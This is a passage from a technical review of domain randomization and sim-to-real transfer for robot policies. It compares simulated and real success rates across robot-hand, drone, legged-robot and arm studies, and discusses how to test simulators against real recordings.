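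The policy in the fourth row matters most for the inclusion claim. It was trained with the full variation in mass, friction and damping, but without delays, slack or tracking faults. It did as badly as the policy trained with those effects and no variation in the physics parameters, so varying the parameters the engine already had did not make up for the missing effects. In the puck-pushing experiments, too, the policies that did worst on the real robot were those trained with fixed timing or without sensor noise.

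Memory also helped. The policy with a recurrent memory had a median of 13, while two versions without memory in the policy had medians of 3.5 and 3. The comparison is weakened because the team collected these results at different times and repairs changed the hand. In simulation, policies with and without memory learned the task equally well when nothing was randomized, but not when the task was randomized, as one would expect if the policy uses its memory to infer which world it is in. Five seconds into an episode, the contents of the memory predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

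### Automatic domain randomization

Choosing the randomization ranges by hand had taken months of trying policies on the robot and adjusting the simulator. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) replaced this manual process with automatic domain randomization, an algorithm that widens each range as the policy improves.

1. Every parameter starts at one value, usually measured on the real hand, so the envelope contains a single simulated world.
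2. In about half of the episodes, the program picks one parameter and fixes it at the lower or upper end of its current range. It draws all the other parameters at random, runs the policy and records the score.
3. When one end of a range has 240 recorded scores, the program averages them. If the average is at least 20 successes, that end moves outward by a small step. If it is 10 or less, the end moves inward. The program then clears the scores for that end and starts again.
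4. In the other episodes, the program draws every parameter from its current range, and the policy trains as usual. The data from the test episodes also go into training.

One step changes the largest permitted block size by only about 0.3%, so it takes about 50 successful widenings to go from the nominal size to a block 16% larger. By the end of training, the ranges were far wider than those the team had chosen in 2018.

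| Parameter | Chosen by hand in 2018 | Found automatically in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Block size, relative to average | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.84 to 1.16 |
| Block mass, relative to average | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| Gravity, in metres per second squared | 9.8, with a typical variation of 0.4 along each axis | 6 to 14 |
| Average time between actions, in milliseconds | 81 to 88 | 50 to 150 |

Nobody expects the real hand to operate under gravity of 6 or 14 m/s². The algorithm doesn't estimate which conditions are likely in reality, and it widens a range only because the policy can cope with it. A failure rate over such a distribution is therefore not a sound forecast of real failures, and Akkaya and colleagues don't use it as one.

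The algorithm can only widen the ranges of parameters already in the simulation. To cover effects that nobody had modelled, the team added a second neural network, with new random weights in each episode, that interfered with the motor commands and pushed the object. Its disturbances depended on the positions of the fingers and the object, so they followed a consistent pattern within an episode, as a real mechanical fault might. Policies trained with this network did better in other simulated worlds than policies trained with networks that learned to obstruct them, which the team attributed to the random network's greater diversity.

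The gradual widening also made training faster. Policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges improved more slowly the wider the ranges were, and policies trained with the automatic method overtook all of them in simulation tests.

### Similar simulated scores, very different real ones

Akkaya and colleagues compared eight results on the block task. They ran each policy for 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the robot. The simulated trials used ranges chosen by hand, very similar to those of 2018. The policies trained with automatic ranges had never trained on that distribution, so it served as a test set for them. The sizes in the table below refer to how wide the automatic ranges had become. The failure rates assume, as before, that every rotation has the same chance of failing.

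| Policy | Simulated mean | Real mean | Simulated failures per rotation | Real failures per rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as first reported | 43.4 | 18.8 | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 1.6% | 20% |
| New policy, ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 | 0.7% | 27% |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 | 4% | 42% |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 | 1.6% | 24% |
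| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 | 0.9% | 7% |
| Automatic, XL | 45.0 | 16.0 | 0.4% | 6% |
| Automatic, XXL | 46.7 | 32.0 | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The first two rows show results for the same network. Between the two studies, the team modified the hand, the cage around it and the simulator. The real mean fell from 18.8 to 4.0. If the failure rate had not changed, chance would produce such a difference less than once in 500 times. The simulated median stayed at 50.

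The simulated mean fell from 43.4 to 33.8. In the simulator, which the team had recalibrated to match the hand better, the implied failure rate nearly tripled, while the real rate rose more than fourfold. The simulator therefore reproduced some of the deterioration, but the median alone did not show it.

A median of 50 and a mean of 33.8 also don't fit a constant failure rate well, because if the rate is constant and at least half of the trials reach 50, the mean should be about 36 or more. The failures were probably concentrated in some of the worlds or in the first few rotations, as with the patchy policy described earlier.

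The policy with hand-chosen ranges and the large automatic one had the same training time and settings apart from the ranges. The policy with hand-chosen ranges scored slightly better in simulation, 42.5 against 40.5. On the robot it managed 2.7 rotations and the automatic one managed 13.3, so an engineer choosing by simulated score would have picked the policy that did worse on the robot.

From the hand-chosen ranges to the XXL version, the mean score rose by a tenth in simulation and twelvefold on the real hand. The limit of 50 exaggerates this contrast, because a policy that already scores 42.5 in simulation has little room to improve. Failures per rotation fell by more than half in simulation but by a factor of about 15 on the real hand.

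The real hand could still be an unlucky random draw from the simulated worlds. For the policy with hand-chosen ranges, at most 16% of those worlds can have an average score of 2.7 or lower, and the share can reach 16% only if every trial in all the others has 50 rotations.

A safety factor measured on one policy is a poor guide to the next. Such a factor, like the k of the density bound, is a fixed number that multiplies the simulated failure rate to allow for reality being harsher than the simulator. In this table it would have to be about 7 for the XXL policy and about 40 for the one with hand-chosen ranges, although both ran in the same simulated worlds and on the same model of hand.

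The guarantee in Theorem 4 weakens as the ranges widen, but scores on the real hand rose as the automatic ranges grew. The narrower ranges may have left out the real hand, or the wider ones may have produced a more general policy. Longer training may also explain the rise, since the small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single run, and XL and XXL trained longer and with more computing power.

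With only ten trials per policy, the four lowest real means, from 1.4 to 4.0, are hard to tell apart. The XXL policy had 6 failures in 326 attempts, and the 2018 policy on its original hardware had 9 in 197. If both had the same failure rate, a split at least this favourable to XXL would occur about 7% of the time. The difference between XXL and the hand-chosen ranges is much more certain. The 95% interval for the real failure rate is roughly 0.7% to 4% for XXL and 14% to 44% for the hand-chosen ranges.

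### Vision without randomization

The Rubik's cube task needed a second network to estimate the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. Akkaya and colleagues trained one version on randomized images and another on unrandomized ones.

| Training images | Orientation error, simulated | Orientation error, real | Position error, simulated | Position error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | 6.5° | 7.8° | 2.6 mm | 6.5 mm |
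| Not randomized | 3.95° | 128.83° | 3.0 mm | 69.4 mm |

The version without randomization had the smaller orientation error in simulation, but on real images its orientation error was 128.83 degrees and its position error was 69 millimetres. Two random orientations differ by about 126 degrees on average, so its orientation estimates were no better than guessing. The position error was larger than the width of the cube.

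With automatic randomization, the error could even be larger in simulation than on real images. The vision network trained with the widest ranges misjudged the cube's orientation by 15.8 degrees in simulation and 7.5 degrees on real images, because the algorithm had made the simulated images very hard. Its position error was smaller in simulation, at 3.6 millimetres compared with 6.2 on real images. The real images therefore didn't resemble typical simulated ones, since they were easier for estimating orientation but harder for estimating position.

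### Solving a Rubik's cube

In the main 2019 experiment, the hand had to apply one fixed sequence of moves to a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out. The full sequence took 43 successful steps, with 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. The team started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as difficult as solving a scrambled one and easier to set up without mistakes. The team ran 10 trials of each policy.

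| Policy | How the system sensed the faces | Mean steps | At least half of the sequence | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, two weeks of training | sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, XL | sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic, XXL | sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
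| Automatic, XXL | cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The best policy solved the hardest kind of scramble in 2 of 10 trials, and another trial stopped one step short. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Over all its trials, the policy failed at about 3% of steps, which would give a complete solution just over a quarter of the time.

These results support the transfer claim for an object that the simulator represented badly. Akkaya and colleagues wrote that there was "no way" to capture the cube accurately in simulation, and they made little effort to match its stiffness and friction to the real one. The trials provide no evidence about the sampling claim, because the table has no simulated scores to compare with the real ones.

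### Adaptation as an explanation

Akkaya and colleagues attribute their results to what they call emergent meta-learning. If the training worlds are varied enough, a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for each one. It does better by learning a general procedure for finding out how the current world behaves, and that procedure can also run on the real robot. On this view, transfer comes from combining a broad training distribution with a network that has memory.

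The best evidence in "Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" that the policy adapts during a trial comes from 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each. Over the first few flips, the time per flip fell from about 5.6 seconds to about 4. After the tenth and thirtieth flips, the researchers wiped the policy's memory, redrew all the physics parameters, or froze a random joint. Each time, the next flip was slower or more likely to fail, and the policy then recovered. When a joint was frozen partway through, the policy never quite matched its performance in trials where a joint was frozen from the start.

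The researchers also trained small networks to predict physical properties from the policy's memory. These networks predicted whether the cube's size was above or below average with more than 80% accuracy. For mass, accuracy was only 50% to 60%, little better than guessing. The team suggests that the policy stores the information useful for its task, and that the cube's mass matters less for turning its faces. Accuracy on the block's size rose from 68% to 83% as the ranges widened, but policies trained on wider ranges also trained longer, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

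All of this happened in simulation. The team also put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy still managed several turns and flips under each condition, although it had not trained on any of these conditions. The team did not measure how much its performance dropped.

If transfer works because the policy adapts, it matters less whether the real world lies inside the range of simulated worlds. A policy that responds to the observed results of its own actions can correct an error without identifying its cause. For example, a worn tendon and a weak motor may both make a finger move less than expected, and the same correction may work for both. The real hand would then only have to behave enough like some simulated hand, at the moments that matter, for the policy's corrections to work.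 This plausibly explains the results with the glove and the badly modelled Rubik's cube.

It gives no way to predict a failure rate, though. If the real hand lay inside the range of the test worlds and memory evened out the policy's failure rate across them, the real failure rate would be close to the simulated one. Even for the XXL policy, the real rate was about seven times higher, so at least one of these two assumptions must be false.

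The same policy also has a second simulated score. The algorithm widens a range only while the policy averages at least 20 successes at the end of that range, and narrows it when the average falls to 10. The XXL policy should therefore have averaged around 10 to 20 successes in its hardest training worlds, unless a range was still growing. It averaged 46.7 in the hand-designed test worlds and 32.0 on the robot. The real score lies between the two simulated ones, and which of them is treated as the simulated score depends on the choice of distribution.

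The accuracy of the simulator contributed to the results, as did the breadth of randomization. Before the main experiments, the team improved its model of the hand, especially how the last two joints of each finger bend together. On a simplified cube with only two moving parts, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 face turns on the robot over ten trials, and one trained in the new simulator averaged 14.3. The improved model moved the centre of the distribution closer to the real hand, and the effect was large.

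### Breadth and hardware

In *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020) of OpenAI directly tested the idea that wider ranges give better transfer. They took policies from different stages of three training runs with automatic randomization and gave each policy 20 trials on the block task, alternating between policies. In the first run, the mean real-world score rose from 1.55 rotations to 3.35 as the ranges first widened, then only to 3.95 as they widened further. In the second run, two policies with very different ranges scored 3.75 and 3.70. In the third, the score rose from 1.90 to 3.15, then fell to 2.55 as the ranges kept widening, though that drop could be due to chance.

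Zhang and colleagues conclude that wider ranges are not always associated with better real performance. Real performance was more closely associated with how well a model trained in the same simulated worlds could predict recorded movements of the real hand.

One Rubik's cube policy was run in eight separate deployments, on three hands of the same type, in two cages, and with varying amounts of wear and miscalibration. Its average score ranged from 4.3 to 20.3 steps. If the failure rate per step is constant, it was roughly 19% in the worst deployment and 4% in the best. Ten trials on one hand therefore measure the policy's performance on that hand in that week. An engineer who wants a real failure rate for a product would learn more by testing more hands than by running more trials on one.

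### DeXtreme

In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) repeated the block task at Nvidia with cheaper equipment. They used the four-fingered Allegro Hand, which had motors instead of tendons and a fixed wrist, and located the block with three ordinary cameras in an open laboratory. Their best policy trained in 2.5 days on eight graphics processors.

Handa and colleagues compared ranges chosen by hand with automatic ones. The automatic version widened the range of the block's friction from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.6 times its nominal value. The policy trained this way also learned to tolerate late or repeated observations, with a chance of up to 47% per step that the block's position was out of date. They found that training with such delays and noise was critical to good performance on the robot. One weakness they point out is that the algorithm treats every parameter separately, so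 the final ranges can depend on the order in which they grew, and a policy may become more robust to one property but less robust to another.

Each policy ran ten trials on each of three days, with no limit of 50.

| Policy | Simulated mean | Real means on three days | Real failures per rotation, all 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | about 35 | 14.8, 11.9, 10.0 | 7.6% |
| Automatic ranges | 38.4 | 27.8, 26.6, 20.8 | 3.8% |

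As in 2019, the two policies had similar scores in simulation, but one scored about twice as high as the other on the real hand. Part of the drop from simulation to reality may come from the vision system, because in simulation the policy got the block's position from the physics engine, with added noise, while on the real hand it depended on the cameras.

Scores dropped similarly from simulation to the robot in a stricter test, where the hand had to keep the block at its target for ten control steps (a third of a second) before the next target appeared. The automatic policy scored 33.3 in simulation and 21.0, 20.1 and 16.6 on the robot.

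Handa and colleagues also observed that policies trained with identical ranges, differing only in their random seed, performed quite differently on the real hand, though they did not test this rigorously. They suspect there is a "null space" of policies that do about equally well in simulation but differ in reality. Singh and colleagues later reported the same for grasping with colour cameras.

However, the results supported the transfer claim despite poor conditions. The hand had a loose wire in its thumb for most of the trials, and the policy still reached 112 consecutive rotations in the best one.

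### A comparison from 2026

In *DexMani*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) give paired scores for harder and more varied tasks. They recorded people turning objects while wearing a glove with pressure sensors, and used the recordings to train a model of how good human contacts change over time. They used this model to guide reinforcement learning in simulation, with domain randomization to help the policy transfer. The robot, a low-cost LEAP Hand with 16 joints, had to unscrew caps, rotate loose objects and turn faucets. A trial succeeded if the object made at least one full turn.

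The simulated figures come from 1,000 episodes per object, repeated with three random seeds, and the real ones from ten trials per task.

| Task | Simulated success, training objects | Simulated success, new objects | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a cap | 65% | 39% | 6 of 10 |
| Rotate an object | 51% | 39% | 3 of 10 |
| Turn a faucet | 80% | 70% | 1 of 10 |

Ten trials are too few to show whether the real success rate differs from the simulated one for caps and loose objects, but they are enough for faucets. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time would succeed at most once in ten trials in only about one of 7,500 such experiments. The faucet was also the easiest of the three tasks in simulation and the hardest on the robot.

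Chen, Luo and colleagues present the trials as a demonstration that the method transfers to a physical hand, and list better transfer as future work. Their study was about learning from human demonstrations, and they say little about their randomization ranges, so the faucet result may reflect a modest effort at randomization. One study of one hand is also weak evidence of how common such reversals are in current work, but it does show that in 2026 a policy can still succeed often at a contact-heavy task in simulation and very rarely on a real hand.

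## Experiments that vary how much is randomized

Researchers have trained policies for drones, arms and legged robots with different amounts of randomization. On most of these robots, a little variation in the physics helped, sometimes enormously. More variation usually made the robot slower or less accurate, and in some cases the policy learned nothing. If a policy transferred whenever the real world lay inside the range of simulated worlds, widening the range could never hurt, because a wider range contains every world that a narrower one does.

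### What width costs

A walking robot trained on surfaces from ice to rubber that can't sense which one it is on will take the short, careful steps that ice requires, even on rubber. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that a policy trained across widely different physics can be too cautious even on the robot it was designed for, and that implausible combinations of parameters can teach it the wrong behavior.

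Memory reduces this loss of speed, since the robot can test the floor and then speed up. Learning to do so takes longer, though, as it did for OpenAI's block-turning hand. If the simulated worlds are hard enough, an untrained policy almost never succeeds in them and has little to learn from.

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested domain randomization in a case where the real system lay within the simulated range by construction. The "real" system was itself a simulated pendulum, with a hidden mass of 2 and a hidden length of 1.5. Scores were negative, and closer to zero was better. Training with both values wrongly guessed as 1 gave a score of −771. Training on masses and lengths drawn uniformly from 0.3 to 3 gave −749, a difference well within the noise. Training at values estimated from 50 recorded runs gave −337.

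The setup of the pendulum study favours measurement, as Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge, because only two numbers were unknown and the simulator had no unmodelled effects. They also trained every policy for the same 75,000 steps, and training over a wide range may take more. Even so, the study shows that a range can contain the true system and still be nearly useless for training.

### Fitted and widened ranges on real drones

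Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, ran the comparison on two real racing drones, a 3-inch and a 5-inch model. Each drone had 12 seconds to fly through as many gates as possible on a figure-eight track, with a neural network commanding the motors directly. The researchers estimated each drone's parameters from flight data, then trained separate policies while varying every parameter by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30% around its fitted value. They also trained one general policy for both drones on much wider ranges.

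They then repeated every real flight in the simulator from the same starting conditions. The table gives the average reward over three flights.

| Training | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted values only | 81 | 8 | 99 | 13 |
| Within 10% | 78 | 60 | 95 | 72 |
| Within 20% | 70 | 56 | 90 | 71 |
| Within 30% | 61 | 54 | 74 | 63 |
| General policy | 70 | 49 | 77 | 61 |

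The policy trained without randomization had the best score in simulation and the worst in reality on both drones. It took the 3-inch drone through 46 gates in simulation but only five to seven in reality. Ten percent randomization was enough to fix this, and more than that reduced the real reward.

On the 3-inch drone, the sim-to-real drop shrank from 18 points at 10% randomization to 7 points at 30%, but the real reward also fell, from 60 to 54. Choosing the policy with the smallest drop would therefore give the slower drone. The exact best amount of randomization is uncertain, because each row of the table comes from a single network, and on the 5-inch drone the 20% network passed slightly more gates than the 10% one.

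Ferede and colleagues designed the general ranges to include both drones, but according to the published numbers, they don't. Four parameters, one per motor, describe how strongly each motor turns the drone about one axis. The general distribution keeps each of them within 50 of a shared value, so no two can differ by more than 100. The fitted values for the 3-inch drone run from 479 to 650, which puts it outside the general distribution. The general policy still flew the real drone through 31 gates in each flight. But in simulation, policies trained within 30% of one drone's values crashed in almost every flight on the other.

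Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy...*, got a different result with the Crazyflie, a much smaller drone. Their policy followed a figure-eight path most accurately when they trained it on the fitted values alone, with an average error of 2.8 centimetres. Randomizing any one of four parameters by 10% raised the error to 3.4–4.1 centimetres, and randomizing it by 30% raised the error to 5.0–6.6 centimetres.

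The difference from the racing drones probably arises because the rest of the design left less need for randomization. The Crazyflie flew this path at up to 1.6 metres per second, while the racing drones exceeded 11. The Crazyflie's policy commanded total thrust and rates of rotation, and a conventional onboard controller turned these into motor speeds and corrected some of the errors. The training reward also discouraged abrupt changes of command.

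Chen, Yu and colleagues then deliberately set one simulator parameter 30% too high. With the wrong thrust coefficient, which relates motor speed to lift, the error rose to 10.7 centimetres, and randomizing by 30% around the wrong value brought it back to 3.5. With the wrong mass, the drone failed, and the same randomization did not help. In both cases the randomized range contained the measured value, running from 0.91 to 1.69 times that value.

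An earlier study, *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (2019), tested one policy in flight on several drones of different sizes and found that randomization improved results only moderately over training without it.

### Walking with and without randomized physics

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) made the strongest case against routine randomization in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*. An earlier project had needed both randomization and further adaptation on the physical robot to get the Laikago, a four-legged robot, to walk. Xie and colleagues trained policies to trot and pace without either, and the policies worked on the real robot.

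Two design choices replaced the randomization. The policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, which let it detect and correct sideways drift. The motors were also much softer. Each motor pulls its joint towards a target angle with a force proportional to the remaining error, and Xie and colleagues set the constant of proportionality to 40, compared with 220 in the earlier project. At 40 the joint never quite reaches its target, so the target effectively sets a force, and a leg that touches the ground early gives way.

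To test whether randomization could make up for omitting these choices, they trained pacing policies without the velocity estimate and trotting policies with a constant of 160, each with and without random mass, inertia, motor stiffness and delay. All four kinds of policy failed on the robot. The pacing robot often fell sideways, and small errors in footfall timing upset the stiff trotting robot. They therefore call randomization "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings.

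They also measured the performance lost to randomization. In simulation, the pacing policy without velocity feedback could carry 18 extra kilograms when trained without randomization and 9 when trained with it. But the randomized policy tolerated a delay of 38 milliseconds instead of 12, although the robot's real delay was below 4. With the better design, randomization lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second.

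Randomization did help against one large, specific error, the delay. With policies trained without randomization, the robot fell when the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds. Randomizing only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds, produced a policy that could handle a delay of 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot.

The real-robot evidence is limited because Xie and colleagues tested one policy per gait and counted ten seconds without falling as a success. They also tuned the motor constant by hand, so experience with the robot supplied some of the knowledge that randomization might have replaced. They expected larger gaps between simulation and reality for running and jumping.

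More recent work on a humanoid robot suggests that the kind of variation can matter more than its width. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, point out that changing a simulator parameter has the same effect as adding extra torque at the joints. Randomizing parameters can therefore produce only the patterns of extra torque that the simulator's equations allow, and transfer by coverage requires the real error to be one of these patterns. They instead generated the extra torque with a small neural network similar to the one OpenAI had used for the Rubik's cube, and gave it new random weights in each episode. Apart from a random delay, they left the simulator parameters fixed.

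On a laboratory floor, the 100-kilogram robot walked about equally well whether its policy was trained with randomized parameters or random torques. On a soft gym mat six centimetres thick, every policy trained with randomized parameters fell, while every policy trained with random torques got across. Widening the existing ranges of mass and friction would not have simulated a soft floor. In simulation, the random-torque policy also did better in the parameter-randomized worlds that the other policy had trained in, succeeding in 99.7% of episodes against 94.1%.

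### Widening the ranges as far as the policy can cope

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, let an algorithm called DORAEMON choose the width. It looks for the randomization distribution with the greatest spread in which the policy still succeeds often enough:

maximise H(p), subject to P(success) ≥ α.

Here p is the randomization distribution, α is a success rate the designer chooses, and H is the entropy, a measure of spread. For a uniform range, the entropy is the logarithm of the width.

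1. The designer sets outer limits for every parameter and defines success, for example that a box ends up within 3 centimetres of a target. Every parameter starts with a narrow distribution.
2. The program draws a batch of worlds, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy as usual.
3. It uses the same episodes to estimate how often the policy would succeed under other distributions close to the current one. To do this, it gives more weight to episodes from worlds that the new distribution would make more likely.
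4. It moves to the nearby distribution with the highest entropy whose estimated success rate is at least α.
5. If the success rate under the current distribution is below α, it first looks for the nearby distribution with the highest success rate. It starts widening again only if that one reaches α.

DORAEMON adjusts all the parameters together and needs no separate test episodes, whereas automatic domain randomization uses such episodes to test one end of one range at a time.

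Tiboni and colleagues set α to 0.5. One of their examples is a cart that must hold its position on a slope. If its motor can push with a force of half the cart's weight, it can hold on slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the algorithm keeps adding steeper slopes until the cart fails about half the time. The designer therefore sets the failure rate over the final training distribution by choosing α, and that rate does not indicate how often a real cart would fail.

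They tested the method on an arm that pushes a box whose centre of mass is off to one side, with 17 randomized parameters. They trained ten policies with each training method, ran them for 10,000 simulated episodes spread over the whole permitted range, and ran each policy three times on the real arm.

| Training | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 4 of 30 |
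| Full range from the start | 0.02% | 0 of 30 |
| Automatic domain randomization | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| LSDR, which adapts its distribution to do well over a fixed reference range | 38% | 14 of 30 |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 18 of 30 |

Training on the full range from the start was worse than no randomization, because none of the ten policies learned to push the box. DORAEMON came close to that range by widening gradually, which suggests that wide randomization hurts performance partly by making learning harder. Still, its policies did best at an intermediate width and got worse as the distribution approached the maximum. Tiboni and colleagues kept the best policy from each training run for the tests.

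The simulated and real success rates agree to within 9 percentage points in every row, and the methods rank in the same order in both. This supports the sampling claim better than anything in the robot-hand studies. Tiboni and colleagues also varied the real conditions by moving steel bolts inside the box and changing the tabletop. However, with 30 trials, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way. The rates could also agree because some of a method's ten policies never learned to push, and so would fail on any table, real or simulated.

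Results also depend on which worlds are picked from the range. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes a method that learns to pick the worlds in which the policy behaves most differently from how it normally does. On two real-robot tasks, policies trained this way did as well as or better than policies trained on worlds drawn uniformly from the range, and their results varied less from one training run to the next.

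### Which variations matter

Randomizing appearance should reduce a policy's performance less than randomizing physics. A robot should grasp a cube the same way whether the table is green or chequered, so a policy can learn to ignore the table without compromise. But the best action changes with friction, so a policy trained across a range of frictions may have to compromise.

In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove, under their assumptions, that a variation is safe if it leaves the task's rewards and dynamics unchanged. Such variations don't have to look realistic, but they must cover the features that differ between simulation and reality. If the task is to reach a red target, randomizing the colour of the table is safe, but randomizing the colour of the target is not.

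On a real arm that had to touch a target using camera images, a policy trained with randomized and augmented images succeeded in 5 of 10 trials. Two versions that were also trained explicitly to ignore the varied features succeeded in 8 and 7. If the methods that scored 8 and 5 were equally good, the first would still beat the second by at least this much about 17% of the time, so the real trials are only weak evidence for the extra training. Mozifian and colleagues suggest that an unrealistically extreme friction value would also be harmless, but they tested only appearance, and their safety condition excludes friction, which changes how things move.

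Ani, Basevi and Leonardis (2020), in *Quantifying the Use of Domain Randomization*, compared ten kinds of random texture. They trained networks to locate a cracker box and tested them on rendered images of the box with its real, scanned packaging. When the backgrounds were photographs of rooms, zigzag patterns gave the smallest error, and plain colours and colour gradients gave the largest. Plain colours were the most common choice in the studies they surveyed. Against a black background, the type of texture made no clear difference.

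Ani and colleagues could also predict most of this ranking without training on the task. They passed the images through a network already trained on ordinary photographs and measured the distance between the randomized and target images in its internal features. Smaller distances generally went with smaller errors, although the prediction was less reliable for textures overlaid with random noise. This casts some doubt on the idea that realism is unnecessary, since the textures that worked best were the ones closest to the target in these features. But the test images were renderings, so the study is only indirect evidence about real cameras.

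In *Deep Drone Racing* (2019), varying the lighting mattered most and varying the shape of the gates mattered least, because the simulated gates already resembled the real ones. Adding more visual variation always made the policy more robust in simulation. This is evidence for randomizing appearance more widely, although James and colleagues found that going from mild to heavy visual randomization did not improve grasping on their real robots.

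### Coverage or regularization

There are at least two possible explanations for why 10% randomization worked better than none on the racing drones. The real drone's parameters may differ from the fitted values by a few percent, in which case the 10% range includes them and the fitted values alone do not. Or unmodelled effects may put the drone outside every range, and randomization may have helped only by keeping the policy from relying on exact parameter values. Muratore and colleagues describe randomization in this second way, as regularization that keeps a policy from overfitting to individual simulated worlds.

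Both explanations predict that 10% randomization will beat none, and both allow 30% to do worse than 10%. An engineer can therefore compare real scores at different widths to choose a training recipe for that robot, but cannot use them to determine whether the robot lies inside the envelope. That requires measuring how the real machine moves and comparing it with what the simulated ones would have done.

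## Using real measurements to test whether the simulators contain the real world

Designers usually assume the inclusion claim without checking it, although recordings of the physical robot can refute it.

### Replaying recorded actions

To run the test, an engineer logs the real robot's state at each moment, the action it took and the state that followed.

1. Choose one setting of the simulator parameters.
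2. Put the simulated robot into a recorded state, apply the recorded action, and compare the next simulated state with the next recorded one.
3. Repeat this for every step in the log, and then for many other settings.

If a setting inside the chosen ranges reproduces the whole log to within sensor error, the log is consistent with the inclusion claim. If only settings outside the ranges reproduce it, the claim is false, but the designer can make it true by widening the ranges. If no setting reproduces it, widening the ranges cannot help, because the simulator lacks something that the real robot has.

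The test can be quite sensitive. Suppose sensor error alone makes the predicted and recorded positions differ by 1 millimetre in a typical step. Over 1,000 independent steps, the average squared difference for a perfect simulator should be within about 10% of 1 square millimetre. If the average is 1.5 square millimetres even at the best simulator setting, sensor error alone is not a credible explanation. An unmodelled effect of about 0.7 millimetres per step would be enough to produce that average.

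With enough data, the test will reject almost any simulator, since none is exact. The error matters only if it is large enough to affect the task. The bound from As and colleagues helps judge this because it converts the average error per step into a limit on the extra cost in reality. But that average covers states the policy visits in simulation, while the log contains states the real robot visited.

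The test is harder with many parameters. An engineer can easily replay the log for all 8,000 combinations of three parameters with 20 values each, but nobody can try every combination of 95 parameters. An optimization program has to search for a good combination, and one may still exist even if the program doesn't find it. The simulator also can't always start from the recorded state, because the measurements may be incomplete. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) worked with a soft rope, and their cameras could not track how it was bent at each moment. The engineer can still replay the whole sequence of actions from the start, but then small errors build up from step to step.

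Passing the test shows only that a simulator can reproduce the behaviour in the log. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, point out that no method can infer an object's friction from recordings in which the object never moves. Several simulator settings may also fit the log equally well. In *BayesSim* (2019), Ramos, Possas and Fox tried to recover the mass and length of a pole balanced on a cart from recordings of its motion, and found that a lighter, longer pole and a heavier, shorter one both fit the recordings well. This ambiguity matters when the policy moves in ways the log does not cover, so it helps to log the kinds of movement the trained policy will make and to keep some recordings out of the fit for testing.

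### Fitting the distribution to real data

SimOpt, BayesSim and DROPO use real recordings to choose the randomization distribution. None of them includes the test above. Each returns the distribution that fits best, even if it fits badly.

SimOpt, the method of Chebotar and colleagues, alternates between training and fitting.

1. Train a policy on the current distribution, a normal distribution over the simulator parameters.
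2. Run the policy three times on the real robot and record what the sensors measure.
3. Run the same policy in 9,600 simulated worlds drawn from the distribution, and measure how far each simulated run departs from the recorded ones.
4. Shift the distribution towards the worlds with the smallest differences. A limit on the size of the shift keeps the new worlds close to those in which the policy has trained.

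SimOpt doesn't need to copy the real state into the simulator at every step, because the policy reacts to what happens in each simulated run. Those reactions also provide information about things the sensors miss. In one simulated test, the fitting rule left out a cabinet's sideways position, but the fit still improved because the arm moved differently depending on where the cabinet stood.

On a real robot, the first policy for swinging a peg on a rope into a hole missed the hole. After two rounds of fitting the simulator, using six recorded runs in total, the policy succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. A second robot had to open a drawer, and its first policy pushed so hard on the handle that the gripper opened. After one round, it succeeded in all 20 trials. These results compare policies before and after fitting, and the comparison with ordinary wide randomization was done only in simulation.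 Chebotar and colleagues want the policy to behave similarly in simulation and in reality. They regard an exact copy of reality as unnecessary and do not claim that the fitted simulator contains the real world.

BayesSim uses Bayes' rule to estimate how probable each simulator setting is, given a real recording. The engineer runs the simulator under many settings drawn from an initial distribution and stores a short statistical summary of each run. A neural network learns to predict these probabilities from a summary. The engineer then gives the network a summary of the real recording and uses its output as the new randomization distribution.

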